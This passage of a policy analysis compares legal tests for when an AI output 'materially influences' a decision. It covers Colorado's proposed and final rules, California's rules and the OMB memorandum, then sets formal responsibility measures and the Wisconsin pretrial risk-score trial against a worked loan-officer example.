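| | whether the decision-maker's judgement was independent of the output | whether the decision-maker had the knowledge and the authority to decide on that information |

Standard 2 brings back the word "substantial", which lawmakers had just removed, and gives it something more like its ordinary meaning.

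Both standards start from the same presumption, which applies to any tool that limits the options, sets a threshold, or produces a rank, score, recommendation or other inference. The state would presume material influence if the output concerns the person the decision is about, the decision-maker reviews it before or during the process (or someone uses it to screen what the decision-maker sees), and it is consistent with the outcome. The organisation would then need evidence to rebut the presumption.

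Under Standard 1, it could show that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output, never saw the output, or decided against it. It could also show that another documented and consistently applied rule, such as a minimum grade average, determined the decision. All of this is evidence about whether the output caused the decision. If a manager writes "hire Ana" at 10:00, opens the ranking at 10:05 and hires Ana, the ranking didn't change the choice.

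Recording a judgement first proves little, though, if the manager saw only the 20 files the software had selected. It also takes a lot of work, since the manager has to assess every candidate without help, which the employer probably bought the software to avoid.

Under Standard 2, the organisation would show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, that the outcome was consistent with that information, and that the decision-maker had the authority and knowledge to decide. This is evidence that the person could have reached the decision without the tool, but not necessarily that they did. Suppose two finalists have equally strong files, and an expert manager who is free to choose either picks the one with the higher AI score. The files support the choice, but the other candidate would have got the job if the scores had been swapped.

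### One recruiter under both standards

Suppose 200 people apply for a job and software ranks them. A recruiter reads the ranked list, opens the top 10 files and hires the candidate ranked first.

The presumption applies under either standard, because the ranking concerns each applicant, the recruiter saw it before deciding, and she followed it. An analysis by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, reaches the same conclusion about a recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list.

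Under Standard 1, she would struggle to argue that the ranking had only a trivial impact, because it determined which files she opened. It helps that she looked at the files, but she had recorded no judgement of her own before seeing the ranking.

Under Standard 2, she has a better chance with the 10 candidates whose files she opened. If she studied the files carefully, knows the job and could have hired any of the 10, she can say that the files played a significantly larger role than the ranking.

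She has no such answer for the other 190 candidates. Nobody reviewed anything about them except their place on the list, so the employer can't rebut the presumption for them under either standard. They are also most of the people the law is meant to help, since the right to an explanation and a human review belongs to people who were turned down. The choice between the standards therefore matters mainly for the nine rejected candidates whose files she read.

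To escape the law altogether under Standard 2, the employer would have to read all 200 files or reject many applicants on some other ground. For example, if the job requires a nursing licence and 120 applicants don't have one, a higher rank wouldn't have got any of those 120 hired.

All this assumes that each rejection is a separate decision. The employer could argue that it made only one decision, to hire the first candidate, and that reading 10 files was enough review for that. But the presumption's wording, "the individual about whom the decision is being made", favours looking at each applicant separately.

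### What business and privacy groups wanted

SIFMA (2026), the trade association for securities firms, asked for a strengthened version of Standard 2. It also asked that sorting cases for human review not count as materially influencing a decision. But sorting can affect the outcome. Suppose a lender's software approves 900 of 1,000 applications and sends the other 100 to staff, who refuse 40. Staff made all 40 refusals, but those applicants would have been approved if the software hadn't sent them for review.

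The attorney general's office issued an interim draft on 6 October. It chose Standard 2, according to Crenshaw (2026), who commented on the draft for the US Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber welcomed that choice. It also welcomed that an organisation could rebut the presumption by pointing to consistently applied cut-offs or other records from the time of the decision.

It objected to the condition that the output be "consistent with the outcome", saying this "conflates correlation with causation". The presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer independently reached the same answer as the tool, so it would apply more often to an accurate tool.

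The Chamber is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. Suppose a tool and a manager each give the right yes-or-no answer 90% of the time, and neither has access to the other's answer. If their errors are independent, they will both be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they will agree 82% of the time without any influence. The agreement rate alone therefore can't show whether the tool influenced the manager, and the same was true for the banks in the SCHUFA case.

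The argument is weaker as an objection to a presumption, though, because the employer can rebut the presumption and has the records to do it, while a rejected applicant has almost nothing. Deleting the condition without replacing it would also broaden the presumption to cases where the reviewer went against the tool. The Chamber wanted to replace the condition with the rebuttal factors, and the attorney general would then probably have had to show that a review was inadequate.

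The Chamber also wanted to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as "reject anyone with a grade average below 3.0", because they involve no discretion. This makes some sense if the aim is to assign blame for the criterion. But software that misreads a 3.6 as a 2.6 rejects the applicant just as surely as a machine-learning model would.

The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay considered the proposed rules a positive step but also criticised them. EPIC's Kara Williams testified at the public hearing on 26 October that many of the rules would let organisations continue to avoid responsibility. The case of the two equal finalists supports this worry, because an employer could rebut the presumption even though the AI score had decided who got the job. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*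 reports that business groups from technology, banking and other industries complained at the same hearing about conflicts with existing laws and the short time left to prepare.

### The final rules and the xAI lawsuit

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main parts. The presumption now applies if a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the organisation reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". Staney lists a decision that went against the output as evidence that can rebut the presumption, and doesn't mention consistency between the decision and the output as part of the trigger. If that account is complete, the Chamber got the wording it disliked removed, but the change made the presumption broader.

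In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the scores, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it. Staney also quotes Fisher Phillips on the final version: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

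The rebuttal evidence mostly follows Standard 2, but it must also show that the decision-maker "had the time reasonably necessary" for an independent review. An employer whose staff spend about a second on each case, as Cigna's doctors did, would have trouble showing that.

The item about inconsistent decisions is more open to abuse. It does no harm if it helps the employer only in the case where the manager overruled the tool, but if a general record of overrides also helps in other cases, employers have a reason to tell managers to reject a few good recommendations each month.

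When someone asks for a human review, the rules also require the organisation to confirm the request within 10 days and finish within 45, and AI "may not assist" in the review. This should greatly reduce the tool's influence on the second decision, although some will remain if the reviewer knows the first outcome.

None of this will have much force at first. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 law in April 2026 and that enforcement is suspended. Staney adds that the court order lasts until two weeks after the judge's ruling. The rules were also not yet legally final in early December.

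The law still takes effect on 1 January 2027. But only the attorney general can enforce its duties, and usually has to give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. This will delay any court ruling on a close case, such as the one with the equal finalists. People can't sue under the new law, but they can still sue for discrimination under existing law, and the new law divides fault in those cases between the tool's developer and the organisation that used it.

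### California's narrower rule

California's rules on automated decisions, which belong to its consumer privacy law, also take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover only tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, this means that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they meet three conditions:

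- They know how to interpret and use the output.
- They review and analyse the output and any other relevant information.
- They have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

These conditions look a lot like Colorado's Standard 2, but in California a good review takes the tool outside the rules directly, even if the output changed the decision. In Colorado, a good review is evidence that the output played a small part, and the organisation has to produce that evidence whenever the presumption applies.

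A qualified person with full authority can review the evidence and still make the system's mistake. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the radiologists were trained to read the images, looked at them, and were free to reject the system's suggestions, so they would probably all have counted as involved. Yet their accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were wrong.

The recruiter with 200 applicants would fare slightly better under California's test than under Colorado's. She was probably involved in the decisions about the 10 people whose files she read. For the other 190, she reviewed only the ranking, so a regulator could say the software had substantially replaced her. The two states might therefore reach the same conclusion about most of the applicants.

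California's privacy law applies to an employer only if it has more than roughly $28 million in annual revenue, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or makes most of its money from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's law has no minimum size and covers nonprofits.

A business covered by California's rules must tell people, before it uses the tool, whether the output will be the only factor in the decision and what part a human will play. It must generally also let them either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, though there are exceptions, including for some hiring tools. These duties are heavier than Colorado's in some respects, but a business can avoid them by employing qualified reviewers. Everyone benefits if those reviewers are good, but if they are qualified and still nearly always defer to the tool,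 applicants lose the notice and the appeal and gain very little in return.

### Comparing the wordings

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which told federal agencies to treat the AI they use as "high-impact" if its output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A principal basis is presumably one of the most important reasons for a decision, so this test requires more influence than a substantial factor does.

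The factor with the most weight may not be the one that decides actual cases. Say an agency awards up to 70 points for low income and up to 30 for an AI score, and grants a benefit to anyone with at least 80 points. Income looks like the principal basis for the decision. But if every applicant is poor and gets between 60 and 62 points for income, the AI score decides nearly every case, because anyone with an AI score of 20 or more gets the benefit and anyone below 18 doesn't.

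The table orders the tests in this and the preceding two sections from the broadest to the narrowest.

| Test | How much influence it requires | A tool it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 law | The output assists and could alter the decision | One that produces its output after the decision |
| EU AI Act, for listed uses | Any impact on the substance of the decision | Translation software whose errors officials can't detect |
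| Colorado, Standard 1 | More than a trivial impact | A score that the manager saw only after recording the same decision |
| Colorado, Standard 2 | A substantial factor | A score that broke a tie between two carefully reviewed finalists |
| SCHUFA judgment | The lender "draws strongly" on the output | A score that changes one refusal in ten |
| OMB memorandum | A principal basis for the decision | A score with a low weight that decides cases because the other factors barely vary |
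| California | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | A recommendation that a qualified reviewer analyses and always accepts |
| GDPR's "solely", read literally | The whole decision | Software whose refusals an employee approves with one click |

Standard 1 is right to exclude the score where the manager had already reached the same decision without it. But most of the other examples are tools that change outcomes, and the standard would still not cover them.

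The order is only approximate, since "draws strongly" and "principal basis" are vague enough that their order could be reversed. A more serious problem is that the tests don't all measure the same thing. California's test, like the UK's, is mainly about how a person worked, while the SCHUFA judgment relied on outcomes, so a score could meet the SCHUFA test but not California's.

The reverse can happen with California and the OMB. Suppose a fully automatic system grants loans almost entirely on income and gives an AI score 2% of the weight. Nobody reviews the result, so the system as a whole has replaced human decision-making in California's sense. Under the OMB's wording, the AI score would hardly be a principal basis. (The OMB's rules don't apply to private lenders, but a federal agency could build the same system.)

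The broader tests are harder to evade by splitting a tool into parts. A company that replaces one decisive score with four, each with a quarter of the weight, can argue that no single score is a principal basis for the decision, but it would find it much harder to argue that all four are trivial.

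## Formal measures of responsibility: three answers for one loan officer

Computer scientists and engineers have tried to quantify responsibility for a decision, but their measures give different results. When a bank's loan officer sees a system's recommendation before deciding, the officer is fully responsible for a denial under one measure and has a 29% share of the responsibility under another. A direct comparison suggests that the recommendation changes about 7 in 100 decisions.

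Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The rough test for causal share applies much the same standard over many decisions.

The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the outcome. Suppose a bank denies a loan if either the officer or the system rejects the application, and both reject it. If the officer had approved it, the system's rejection would still have led to a denial, and vice versa. Neither rejection passes the test, so the denial seems to have no cause.

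### Counting the changes that would make an act decisive

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, begin with the same problem in an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, changing one vote makes no difference, so no voter passes the but-for test. They instead count an act as a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some set of other changes (with restrictions that rule out spurious causes). Its degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive.

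In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the election, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each majority voter is already decisive and has a degree of 1, while the five losing voters have 0. At the bank, one change is enough to make either "no" decisive, so the officer and the system each get 1/2.

These degrees need not add up to 1. In a 6–5 vote, they add up to 6. If it takes two rocks to break a bottle and two children throw one each, each child has a degree of 1.

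An officer who copies the system is in the same position as those children. The applicant would have got the loan if the system had recommended approval, or if the officer had refused to copy its recommendation. The system and the officer therefore both score 1, whether the officer's review took a second or an hour. That score is sensible as a measure of whether the officer could have stopped this denial. But every necessary link in a chain scores 1, so the measure can't separate a system that needs close supervision from one that doesn't.

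It also gives little weight to the size of each party's contribution. In an example in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one person controls 1,000 votes, another controls one, and both back the winner. If the first person can split their votes, the second still has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one change, an even split of the 1,000 votes, would make the second person's vote decisive.

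The measure works somewhat better than a "principal basis" test when one tool is split into several. Suppose a lender replaces one decisive score with four and refuses anyone with at least two low scores. If an applicant has four low scores, two would have to change before either of the remaining two became decisive, so each score has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. That is above zero, but a law with a threshold of 1/2 would not cover any of the four.

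Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what the person knew. The degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility over the situations the person thought possible before acting. If 2 of every 100 recommended denials are wrong and the officer can't tell which, copying a wrong one gives the officer a responsibility of 1 for the wrongful denial but a blame of 0.02. A lawyer could argue for a higher figure based on what the officer should have known, for example if the applicant's payslip in the file showed that the system had misread her salary.

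Under the stricter condition in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) and *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), someone is responsible only if they had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. An officer with the final word meets this condition, but the system doesn't, because the officer could have denied the loan anyway. At the bank where either can deny a loan, neither could have guaranteed an approval, so nobody is responsible for a denial, which both papers call a responsibility gap.

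A bank could create such a gap just by requiring two approvals. A regulator could find the gap by reading the bank's procedures, without data on how people behave, so this is one of the few tests here that a regulator could apply before anyone uses the system.

### How much the system's output leaves unexplained

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, argue that 1/(k+1) is of limited use to system designers, because it looks back at one known set of actions. Designers need to know how much a person will contribute on average over decisions nobody has made yet. ResQu estimates this from how well the system's output predicts the outcome:

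human share = H(outcome, given the system's output) ÷ H(outcome)

H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, it is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂ (1−p). A decision equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain one has 0. The human share ranges from 0, when the person's decision can be predicted exactly from the output, to 1, when the output gives no information about it.

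Douer and Meyer first applied the formula to a model of a weapon operator who has some independent information about each target and combines it perfectly with the system's classification. Although the operator has full authority throughout, their share of responsibility depends mostly on their skill relative to the system's. It falls below 20% if the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from lookalikes, and is close to zero if the system is more than three times as good.

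The operator's share is also the same whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless the operator stops it, if time doesn't matter. But time usually does matter, as it did for the operator with a 20-second veto over the anti-drone gun. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) treats the difference between approving and stopping as fundamental. In that paper, a person who must approve every decision is part of the decision chain, while an overseer stands outside the chain and can step in. Article 22 of the GDPR is about the first role and Article 14 of the AI Act is about the second. The paper's distinction is compatible with the equal shares, since it concerns the system's design and the shares concern the results.

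### Testing the measure on students and a dairy

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students in Tel Aviv played the role of quality inspectors in a factory. They saw rectangles on a screen and had to decide whether each was an intact item or a defective one, which tended to be longer. A red or green light showed a system's classification. Douer and Meyer made the task easy for half the students and hard for the others by changing how much the two groups overlapped in length. Each student did 100 trials with an accurate system and 100 with a less accurate one, and the first 50 of each were mainly for practice.

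| Student's accuracy | System's accuracy | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

A second experiment gave 30 other students the hard task and two accurate systems. The first system weighted the two kinds of mistake the same way as the students' scoring rules. The second was tuned so strongly against missing defects that it showed red about 80% of the time. The model predicted that students would rely much less on the second system, and they did. Their share of responsibility was 85% with the second system (predicted 73%) and 43% with the first (predicted 12%).

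Across the six conditions, the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98. But a correlation can be high even when some predictions are far off, and the model badly underestimated the share of the less accurate students when they had an accurate system. These students overrated their own ability and would have done better by following the light every time. Their larger share made the decisions worse, so a regulator shouldn't treat a high human share as a sign of good oversight.

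The students also found out after each trial whether they had been right. A loan officer may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Officers therefore have much less chance to discover how good the system is, and their actual share could differ even more from the predicted one.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studies a cheese factory in Israel. A sensor alerts the control room when a milk tank is empty, and the operator then presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and signals that a full tank is empty. Even so, 99.975% of alerts are correct.

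Operators thought they could judge a tank's state correctly from memory 90% of the time. But even when an operator doubts an alert, there is about a 99.8% chance that the tank is empty. Leaving the control room to check an empty tank costs about 750 shekels on average, and flushing a full one costs about 5,040, so checking an alert they doubt costs operators 748 shekels on average, while following it costs 11. The best policy is always to follow the alert, which makes the operator's share of responsibility zero.

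Douer and colleagues then told five people at the factory a story in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The factory's control-room operator thought the operator in the story had little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer all considered the operator in the story fully responsible, partly for not consulting the supervisor first.

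Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility supports the managers' view, because the milk would have survived if the operator hadn't pressed the button, but their degree of blame is much closer to the operator's view. Going by the alert alone, the button had a 1 in 4,000 chance of ruining any milk.

Five people at one dairy are weak evidence, but *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found a similar tendency in an experiment. In one story, an AI system tells a person to hack bank accounts and the person does it. In another, the person gives the order and the AI system carries it out. In both, participants judged the person to be more of a cause, and more to blame, than the AI system. If people generally think this way, they will tend to direct complaints about a loan at the officer even if the system determined the decision.

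### One officer and 100 applications

Suppose the system recommends denial for 50 of 100 applications. The officer also denies 50, and matches the system in 95 cases, with the five exceptions spread about evenly between approvals and denials. Without the system's output, the officer's decision is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is 1 bit. With it, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits.

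The human share is therefore about 0.29, and the system's is about 0.71. A 5% rate of disagreement is enough to give the officer 29% of the responsibility because entropy rises steeply when an almost certain outcome becomes slightly less certain.

The share also depends on how common denials are. If the officer and the system each deny only 10 applications in 100 and agree on 95, the human share rises to about 0.52. Always predicting that the officer will approve would be right 90% of the time, so the system's output adds less information about the officer's decision. Two banks with the same agreement rate can therefore have very different ResQu shares.

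The formula also scores good and bad overrides the same. An officer who reverses five recommendations gets 0.29 whether those five were the system's mistakes or were picked at random. An officer could therefore game the score as easily as the employee who approved every fifth low scorer gamed the refusal rate.

Now suppose the bank hides the recommendation from the officer for a random sample of files, much as researchers did with judges in Wisconsin. The officer still agrees with the system on 88% of these files, so showing the recommendation raises agreement by only 7 percentage points, to 95%. They agree so often without it because the officer and the system both look at income, debts and missed payments. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this informational overlap, and the more of it there is, the less the system can add to what the person already knows.

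Applying the ResQu formula to the log of the hidden cases would put the human share at about 0.53 and the system's at about 0.47, even though the officer never saw the system's output. This would be a misuse, because Douer and Meyer intended the formula for systems that pass information to a person. But like an agreement rate, the formula measures only how well the output predicts the decision, and a hidden forecast can predict it very well.

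The formula also counts all the information that the system and the officer share as the system's, though it could equally be counted as the officer's. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) credits the human in a similar way for writing, dividing the information that the human's input shares with the finished text by all the information in the text. Suppose the bank's officer made a first judgement on every file, then switched to the system's answer in 7 of the 12 cases where they disagreed. The final decision matches the first judgement in the other 93 cases, which gives the officer a share of about 0.63. Together with the system's 0.71 under ResQu, the shares total about 1.34, which exceeds 1 because both measures count the shared information.

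The 7-point difference can also mislead, because it shows how much the bank's decisions would change if it switched the recommendations off, not what would happen if they were wrong. The officer gave way in 7 of the 12 disagreements, or 58% of the time. If the officer gave way that often in every case, reversing all 100 recommendations would reverse about 58 decisions. The true number is probably lower, since those 12 were presumably the close cases, where it is easiest to give way. But a system can change few decisions when it works well and many when it breaks. The effect of wrong recommendations matters more for safety, and the bank could estimate it by planting a few and correcting the resulting decisions before any letters go out.

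### Explaining a single past denial

The 0.29 is an average, so it doesn't measure how far the officer was responsible for rejecting a particular applicant. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) applies the same formula to records of repeated past decisions and adds two measures for a single decision.

The first measure compares what the person would believe using only the system's information, only their own, and both. Suppose a rational loan officer would estimate an applicant's chance of default at 70% using only the system's data, 20% using only their own interview with the applicant, and 60% using both. The combined estimate is much closer to the one based on the system's data, so the officer's share of the information is only about 0.2.

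The second measure rates how reasonable the action was, given everything the officer knew. It is 1 for the action with the best expected result and falls towards 0 for worse ones. A complaint would probably confuse this with how much information the officer contributed, but an officer may have contributed little and still have acted perfectly reasonably, as the dairy operator did.

Both measures need figures that banks seldom record. Somebody has to reconstruct how informative the interview was and estimate the cost of refusing a good borrower. The reasonableness score also depends on the unit used for those costs. A choice that is $500 worse than the best one scores almost 0 if costs are measured in dollars, but about 0.6 if they are measured in thousands of dollars. The two sides in a dispute would have to agree on the unit first, and each would know which one helped its case.

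All versions of ResQu assume that behaviour is stable. If the officer is getting lazier, an average over the whole year will be out of date by December. Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the human share repeatedly, or only over stable periods. Repeated calculation could give a regulator a clearer warning than the agreement rate. If the bank continues to deny half of applications and agreement rises by 4 points, from 95% to 99%, the human share falls from 0.29 to 0.08. The officer may have learned that the system is good, so the next step should be an investigation rather than a penalty.

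### Making the shares add up

A court dividing $10,000 of damages needs shares that add up to the whole, which Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility don't provide. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), Friedenberg and Halpern first work out how far a group could have avoided an outcome, then divide the group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory.

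The first example is a group of 100 fishermen who share a lake. If 10 or more overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least 10 others to overfish, so he does too, and the fish die. Each has an individual blame close to zero because he could have done almost nothing to prevent this alone, although together they clearly killed the fish. The group's blame depends on how much less likely the disaster would have been if the fishermen had coordinated, and it is lower the harder it would have been to coordinate. If no two of them spoke the same language, the group's blame would also be close to zero.

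Someone's Shapley value is how much they add when they join the group, averaged over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time. The shares always add up to the group's total, which is 1 if the group could certainly have prevented the outcome at no extra cost. Friedenberg and Halpern show that only this method meets their conditions.

Suppose a bank wrongly denied 100 loans. Careful reading by the officer would have prevented 40 of these denials, a better system would have prevented 60, and both together would have prevented 80. Careful reading therefore prevents 40 denials on its own but only 20 more once the system is better, for an average of 30. A better system prevents 60 on its own and 40 more once the officer reads carefully, for an average of 50. These averages add up to the 80 avoidable denials, so the officer has 37.5% of the blame for those 80, the system's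 maker has 62.5%, and nobody is to blame for the other 20.

When the officer copies a single wrong denial, either the officer or the system could have prevented it alone, so each gets 1/2. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each of them 1. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also divides responsibility with the Shapley value, but assumes that everyone outside the group under consideration does their best to avoid the harm. Under that assumption, each still gets 1/2 for the copied denial. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with an 80% chance of being able to stop has a higher degree of responsibility than one with a 40% chance.

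The fixed total is useful for dividing a bill but causes problems if duties depend on the shares. Suppose the bank adds a supervisor who could also overrule the denial but, like the loan officer, copies it. Three parties could now have prevented the denial, so each gets 1/3. The maker's share has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3 because the bank hired a supervisor, although the same applicants are denied loans.

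### Comparing the bank with a bank that has no system

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object to the Shapley value for a different reason, that it may assign most of the blame to whoever contributes most to the work. Their framework defines the overall blameworthiness of a combined human-AI system as the increase in the probability of a bad outcome compared with people working alone, or zero if there is no increase. It discounts this blameworthiness if the system saves money or time.

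They then sort individual errors by whether each was avoidable and whether the AI system flagged the case for human review. An error is avoidable if a person working alone would not have made it, and inevitable otherwise. The human who decided the case is responsible for inevitable errors in flagged cases. The AI system and whoever designed the flagging mechanism are responsible for all other errors.

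Qi and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays for pneumonia, with a weaker image classifier as the AI system and a stronger one standing in for the doctor. The weaker model decided the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to the doctor. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.896 for the doctor alone and 0.831 for the two together. Of the 158 errors they made together, 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable and not flagged by the weaker model, and 2 were inevitable and flagged. The doctor was therefore responsible for 2 of the errors.

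More than half of those errors would have happened anyway, but the framework still holds the AI system and its designer responsible for the 83 unflagged ones. Qi and colleagues defend this as a standard of conduct, because a system should ask for help when it is unsure, even if the help turns out to be useless. That is reasonable, but it means the result no longer measures only causation.

The stand-in doctor also never defers to anyone. The framework assumes that once a case reaches a person, the result is the same as if that person had worked alone. Radiologists in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues did much worse when they saw wrong suggestions, so this is a poor assumption for anyone who sees the system's answer first.

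The loan officer sees every recommendation, so the comparison with people working alone is more useful here than the flags. Suppose 4 of the officer's 7 switches corrected a mistake and 3 introduced one. The bank now makes one fewer error per 100 applications, so the system's overall blameworthiness is zero. But a regulator who looked only at this net result would miss the three people who got the wrong decision and would have got the right one from the officer alone. These errors are avoidable, and under the framework the system and its designer are responsible for them.

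(In another case study, on essay grading, Qi and colleagues depart from their own definition. They calculate blameworthiness as 1 minus the system's agreement with the reference grades, or 0.522, and don't subtract the errors that human graders would have made.)

### Choosing a measure for each regulatory question

*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which discusses how mathematicians should disclose their use of AI, points out that a percentage split between human and machine has no stable meaning unless someone specifies the quantity it measures. The same is true at the bank:

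| Question | Measure | Result for the loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Could the officer have stopped this denial? | Chockler and Halpern's degree | 1, and also 1 for a system the officer copied |
| Is the officer's review becoming nominal? | ResQu, recalculated regularly | A human share of 0.29, worrying if it keeps falling |
| How many decisions does the recommendation change? | Agreement with the output shown and hidden | About 7 in 100 |
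| How many wrong recommendations would get through? | Planted errors | Perhaps as many as 58 in 100 |
| How should the parties divide a fixed bill? | Shapley value | 1/2 each for a copied denial |
| Are applicants worse off than with officers alone? | Qi and colleagues' comparison | One error fewer overall, but three new ones |

The figure of 7 in 100 assumes that seeing the recommendation never makes the officer reject it. It could instead make the officer reject it in two cases where they would otherwise have agreed, and switch to the system's answer in nine others. Agreement would still rise by 7 points, but the recommendation would have changed 11 decisions.

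The rows on changed decisions and planted errors are the most relevant for setting a tier, because they come closest to causal share and pass-through. A system that scored low on both could probably have lighter oversight. One that changed few decisions but passed on most of its errors would need safeguards against failure, such as close monitoring after each update, more than it would need a person to review every file.

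ResQu is easier to apply because it needs only the log, so it would work best as a screening tool for deciding where to run an experiment. The regulator shouldn't set the tier from ResQu alone, since it would assign nearly half the responsibility to a system nobody had looked at.

Chockler and Halpern's degree and the Shapley value are better suited to events that have already happened, but they don't settle who should pay. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that records of who contributed what are evidence for decisions about accountability but can't replace those decisions. A jury dividing fault between a driver and a carmaker, as in the Tesla case discussed later, can't rely on a formula alone.

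The measures that depend on behaviour do not give a maker reliable figures before the first sale. The students' results show how far off a prediction can be, even in a simple task with immediate feedback. A maker could run trials with a few customers, but those customers would know that someone was watching. A tier based on such a trial would have to be provisional, and the bank would have to repeat the measurements once its officers were used to the system.

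## Pretrial release in Wisconsin: measuring whether advice changes decisions

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk score with real defendants in much the same way as the hypothetical bank, which hid its recommendation from a random sample of files. From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, the county's court used the score in about half of bail hearings and withheld it in the rest.

People arrested in the county soon appear before a court officer called a commissioner, who decides whether they can leave jail before trial by promising to return to court (a signature bond) or must first deposit money (cash bail). The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) rates each person from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and on the risk of committing a new crime, and flags some people as more likely to commit a violent crime. It uses their age and criminal history, but not their race or gender. A formula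 combines these scores with local policies to recommend a signature bond or cash bail, and the commissioner can ignore the recommendation.

### Withholding the score at random

In the experiment described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived. The commissioner got a printout only for even-numbered cases. It showed the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. The commissioner always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the person's job and family.

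Whether a case number is odd or even is unrelated to the defendant's risk, so the two groups should be alike except for the printout. If decisions differ between the groups by more than chance, the printout is the cause. An agreement rate can't establish that the printout changed decisions, because it doesn't show what the commissioner would have decided without the score.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 cases from the early part of the trial, counting only each person's first arrest. The percentages below are calculated from the case counts in the paper's 2024 preprint.

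| | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, when the PSA recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail, when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

When commissioners weren't shown the recommendations, their decisions matched them 70% of the time. Showing them the score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one decision in 18. The standard error is 2.0 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from just under 2 points to more than 9. Like the bank's 7 points, the 5.6 is a net figure, so the number of changed decisions may be higher.

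Imai and colleagues, using almost the same data, found that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions. The two findings are compatible because the score led to more cash bail where it recommended cash bail and less where it didn't. These changes cancelled out, so 705 people in each group got signature bonds. A regulator who looked only at the total number of people given cash bail before and after a court adopted the tool could easily conclude that it had no effect.

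The trial measured the influence of the whole printout, which may differ from the influence of the score. Some commissioners may have reacted mainly to the summary of someone's criminal history. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer could also see the PSA when the commissioner could, so part of its effect may have come through their arguments. A commissioner who sees hundreds of printouts might also learn what produces a high score and apply the same reasoning when there is no printout. That would make the measured effect too small, although Imai and colleagues found no sign that one case affected the next.

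*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of the full trial. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, showing the score reduced the share of signature bonds from 58% to 45%. Most of the difference was an increase in cash bail of $500 or less. The tool therefore seems to have influenced these cases more than twice as much as it influenced the average case in the early data.

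### Influence without better decisions

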